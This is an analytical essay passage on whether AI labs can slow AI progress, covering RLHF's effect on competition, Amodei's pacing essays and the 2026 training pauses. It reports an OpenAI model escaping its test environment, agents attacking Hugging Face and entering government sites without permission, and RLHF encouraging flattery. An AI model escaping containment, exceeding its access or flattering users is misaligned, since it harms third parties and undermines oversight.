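He also thought the effect on the pace of AI was small. At the time, companies could get most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. As human feedback became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it. Holding it back might even have been dangerous, because developers would have underestimated their models for longer and then made faster and more abrupt progress once they realised their mistake.

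His critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, and that training with human feedback had done much to make it pleasant enough for the public to use. On their account, the method could have had an enormous effect on competition even if its technical contribution was modest.

The disagreement is about two questions. The first is how much later a product as popular as ChatGPT would have appeared without human feedback. In 2021, Google taught a model to follow instructions without having people compare answers, which is some evidence that the delay would have been short. The second is how much of the investment depended on ChatGPT, because the investment also required other decisions, such as Google's managers choosing to respond.

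If the rush required both a popular chatbot and managers willing to respond, removing either would have prevented all of it, just as the company would not have existed without both founders. So critics can't credit each necessary cause with the whole boom and then add up the credits. But Christiano can't reduce his own effect by pointing out that Google's decision was necessary too. His best defence is that somebody else would soon have supplied his part. The evidence favours a delay of months rather than years, though nobody has measured it.

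A separate criticism is that the method rewards whatever people approve of, which can include flattery and confident mistakes. If it mainly teaches a model to look trustworthy, its inventors brought forward a useful product but not much of a safeguard. If it does make models easier to control, they brought forward both, and what matters is which they brought forward by more.

### From steering to slowing down

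In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the forces behind AI were too powerful to stop, but that people could change the order in which they built things and how they used them. He called for more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that developers could detect most problems before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

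By September 2026, Amodei also wanted AI to advance more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In July, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

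Amodei still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now there was plenty to study, and he thought another year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

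This is close to a reversal, but in 2025 he had already suggested that democratic countries might use some of their lead over China to give interpretability time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But someone who believes companies can agree to slow down can no longer say that competition fixes the pace. If an agreement is possible, some of the speed was always a choice, though perhaps one the companies could only make together.

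Amodei also claims that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy responsible practices because customers and recruits want them. He asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

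The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards both better practices and AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. In terms of the example, he is saying that Anthropic's replacement rate may be negative. The recruiting story is evidence that rivals notice what Anthropic does, but it comes from Anthropic's chief executive and doesn't measure how much Anthropic speeds them up.

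### The pauses of 2026

In August, before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run at the end of August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and tests for several weeks that summer.

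In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* connects this pause to several security failures. One agent, for example, had found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access, and others had entered government websites without permission. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

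Anthropic's main delay came later, when it moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers stopped working on capabilities, more than 100 other employees were changing jobs, and smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

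Such a pause delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If a laboratory is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the next advance arrives six weeks late. If it is only two weeks ahead, a rival makes the advance two weeks after the laboratory would have. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Those small gaps explain why the pause sets Anthropic back, and why it may do little to slow anyone else.

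Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

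Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

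### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Altman also matched one of Anthropic's commitments, to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

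Releases continued through the autumn. Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria but released two successors on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some later models inside the laboratories permanently.

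By early December, there was no public sign that Google had slowed down, although release dates are weak evidence about the pace of research. A model released in November may have finished training in the summer. OpenAI had clearly slowed down, at least for a time, but its pauses followed its own accidents, and the first came before Amodei's essay. So there is little evidence that Anthropic's example caused any rival to train less.

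The evaluators are better evidence that one laboratory can influence another, because OpenAI promised them soon after Anthropic did. Laboratories had also been quick to copy one another's published safety policies. Mowshowitz thinks, though, that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators are also a much smaller burden than a pause. One laboratory can apparently spread a practice that requires little of its rivals, but none has yet persuaded the others to give up months of work.

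Governments could require everyone to slow down together, which would mostly prevent others from doing the work that one lab gives up. But the American and Chinese governments both reacted badly to this proposal. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

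Employees have also tried to act together. *Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter from people who work at AI companies, and Amodei's September essay links to it. Signing a letter takes much less sacrifice than joining a mass resignation, because the signatories keep their jobs and whatever influence they have at work. It also puts less pressure on an employer. Several chief executives now say they agree with the letter's aim, but it would be hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the July attack, which alarmed employees and managers alike.

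### What a billion-dollar offer shows

Companies wouldn't pay fortunes for researchers who were easy to replace. Drago writes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another $500 million. Drago takes this as support for his view that a few talented researchers can choose which kind of AI gets built. He also thinks the shortage of talent is why Barnett and colleagues tell potential recruits that the outcome is inevitable, though they wouldn't need to recruit anybody if it were.

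The second point is not quite fair, because people who believe a technology is coming anyway can still want it sooner or want to be the ones who profit from it.

A researcher's pay reflects her value to her employer, which can be very different from what the world would lose without her. A company that spends $50 billion a year on AI, and expects one researcher to make that spending 1% more productive, could reasonably pay her $500 million a year. If she would otherwise have done the same work for a competitor, hiring her changes who owns the result but has little effect on when it arrives. Large offers are good evidence that the company can't easily find someone else as good, but weaker evidence that she would discover something nobody else would find for years.

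AI systems that do research could change how much one researcher or laboratory can influence. The non-profit METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and stayed in charge of the work.

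In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but both figures could be true. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. The unchanged part then takes up about 91% of the time, up from 45%.

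In that situation, AI makes researchers whose main skill is writing code easier to replace, because any laboratory can run thousands of copies of a program that competes with them. It makes researchers harder to replace if they are unusually good at choosing experiments, or at whatever else AI can't yet do, because that work now limits everybody's progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that is right, one would expect very large offers to a few people.

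Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish explained that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If that was the reason, Anthropic believes it knows something that its rivals don't, and that they could quickly use it if they found out. Its lead would then depend on secrecy as well as talent, and an employee who knew the secret could shorten that lead just by changing jobs.

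OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of the company's acceleration in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less of it to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But he thinks AI could help discover improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. If AI systems eventually choose the experiments too, a laboratory could replace a departing researcher by buying more computing time. The hardest people to replace would then be those who decide what the systems work on.
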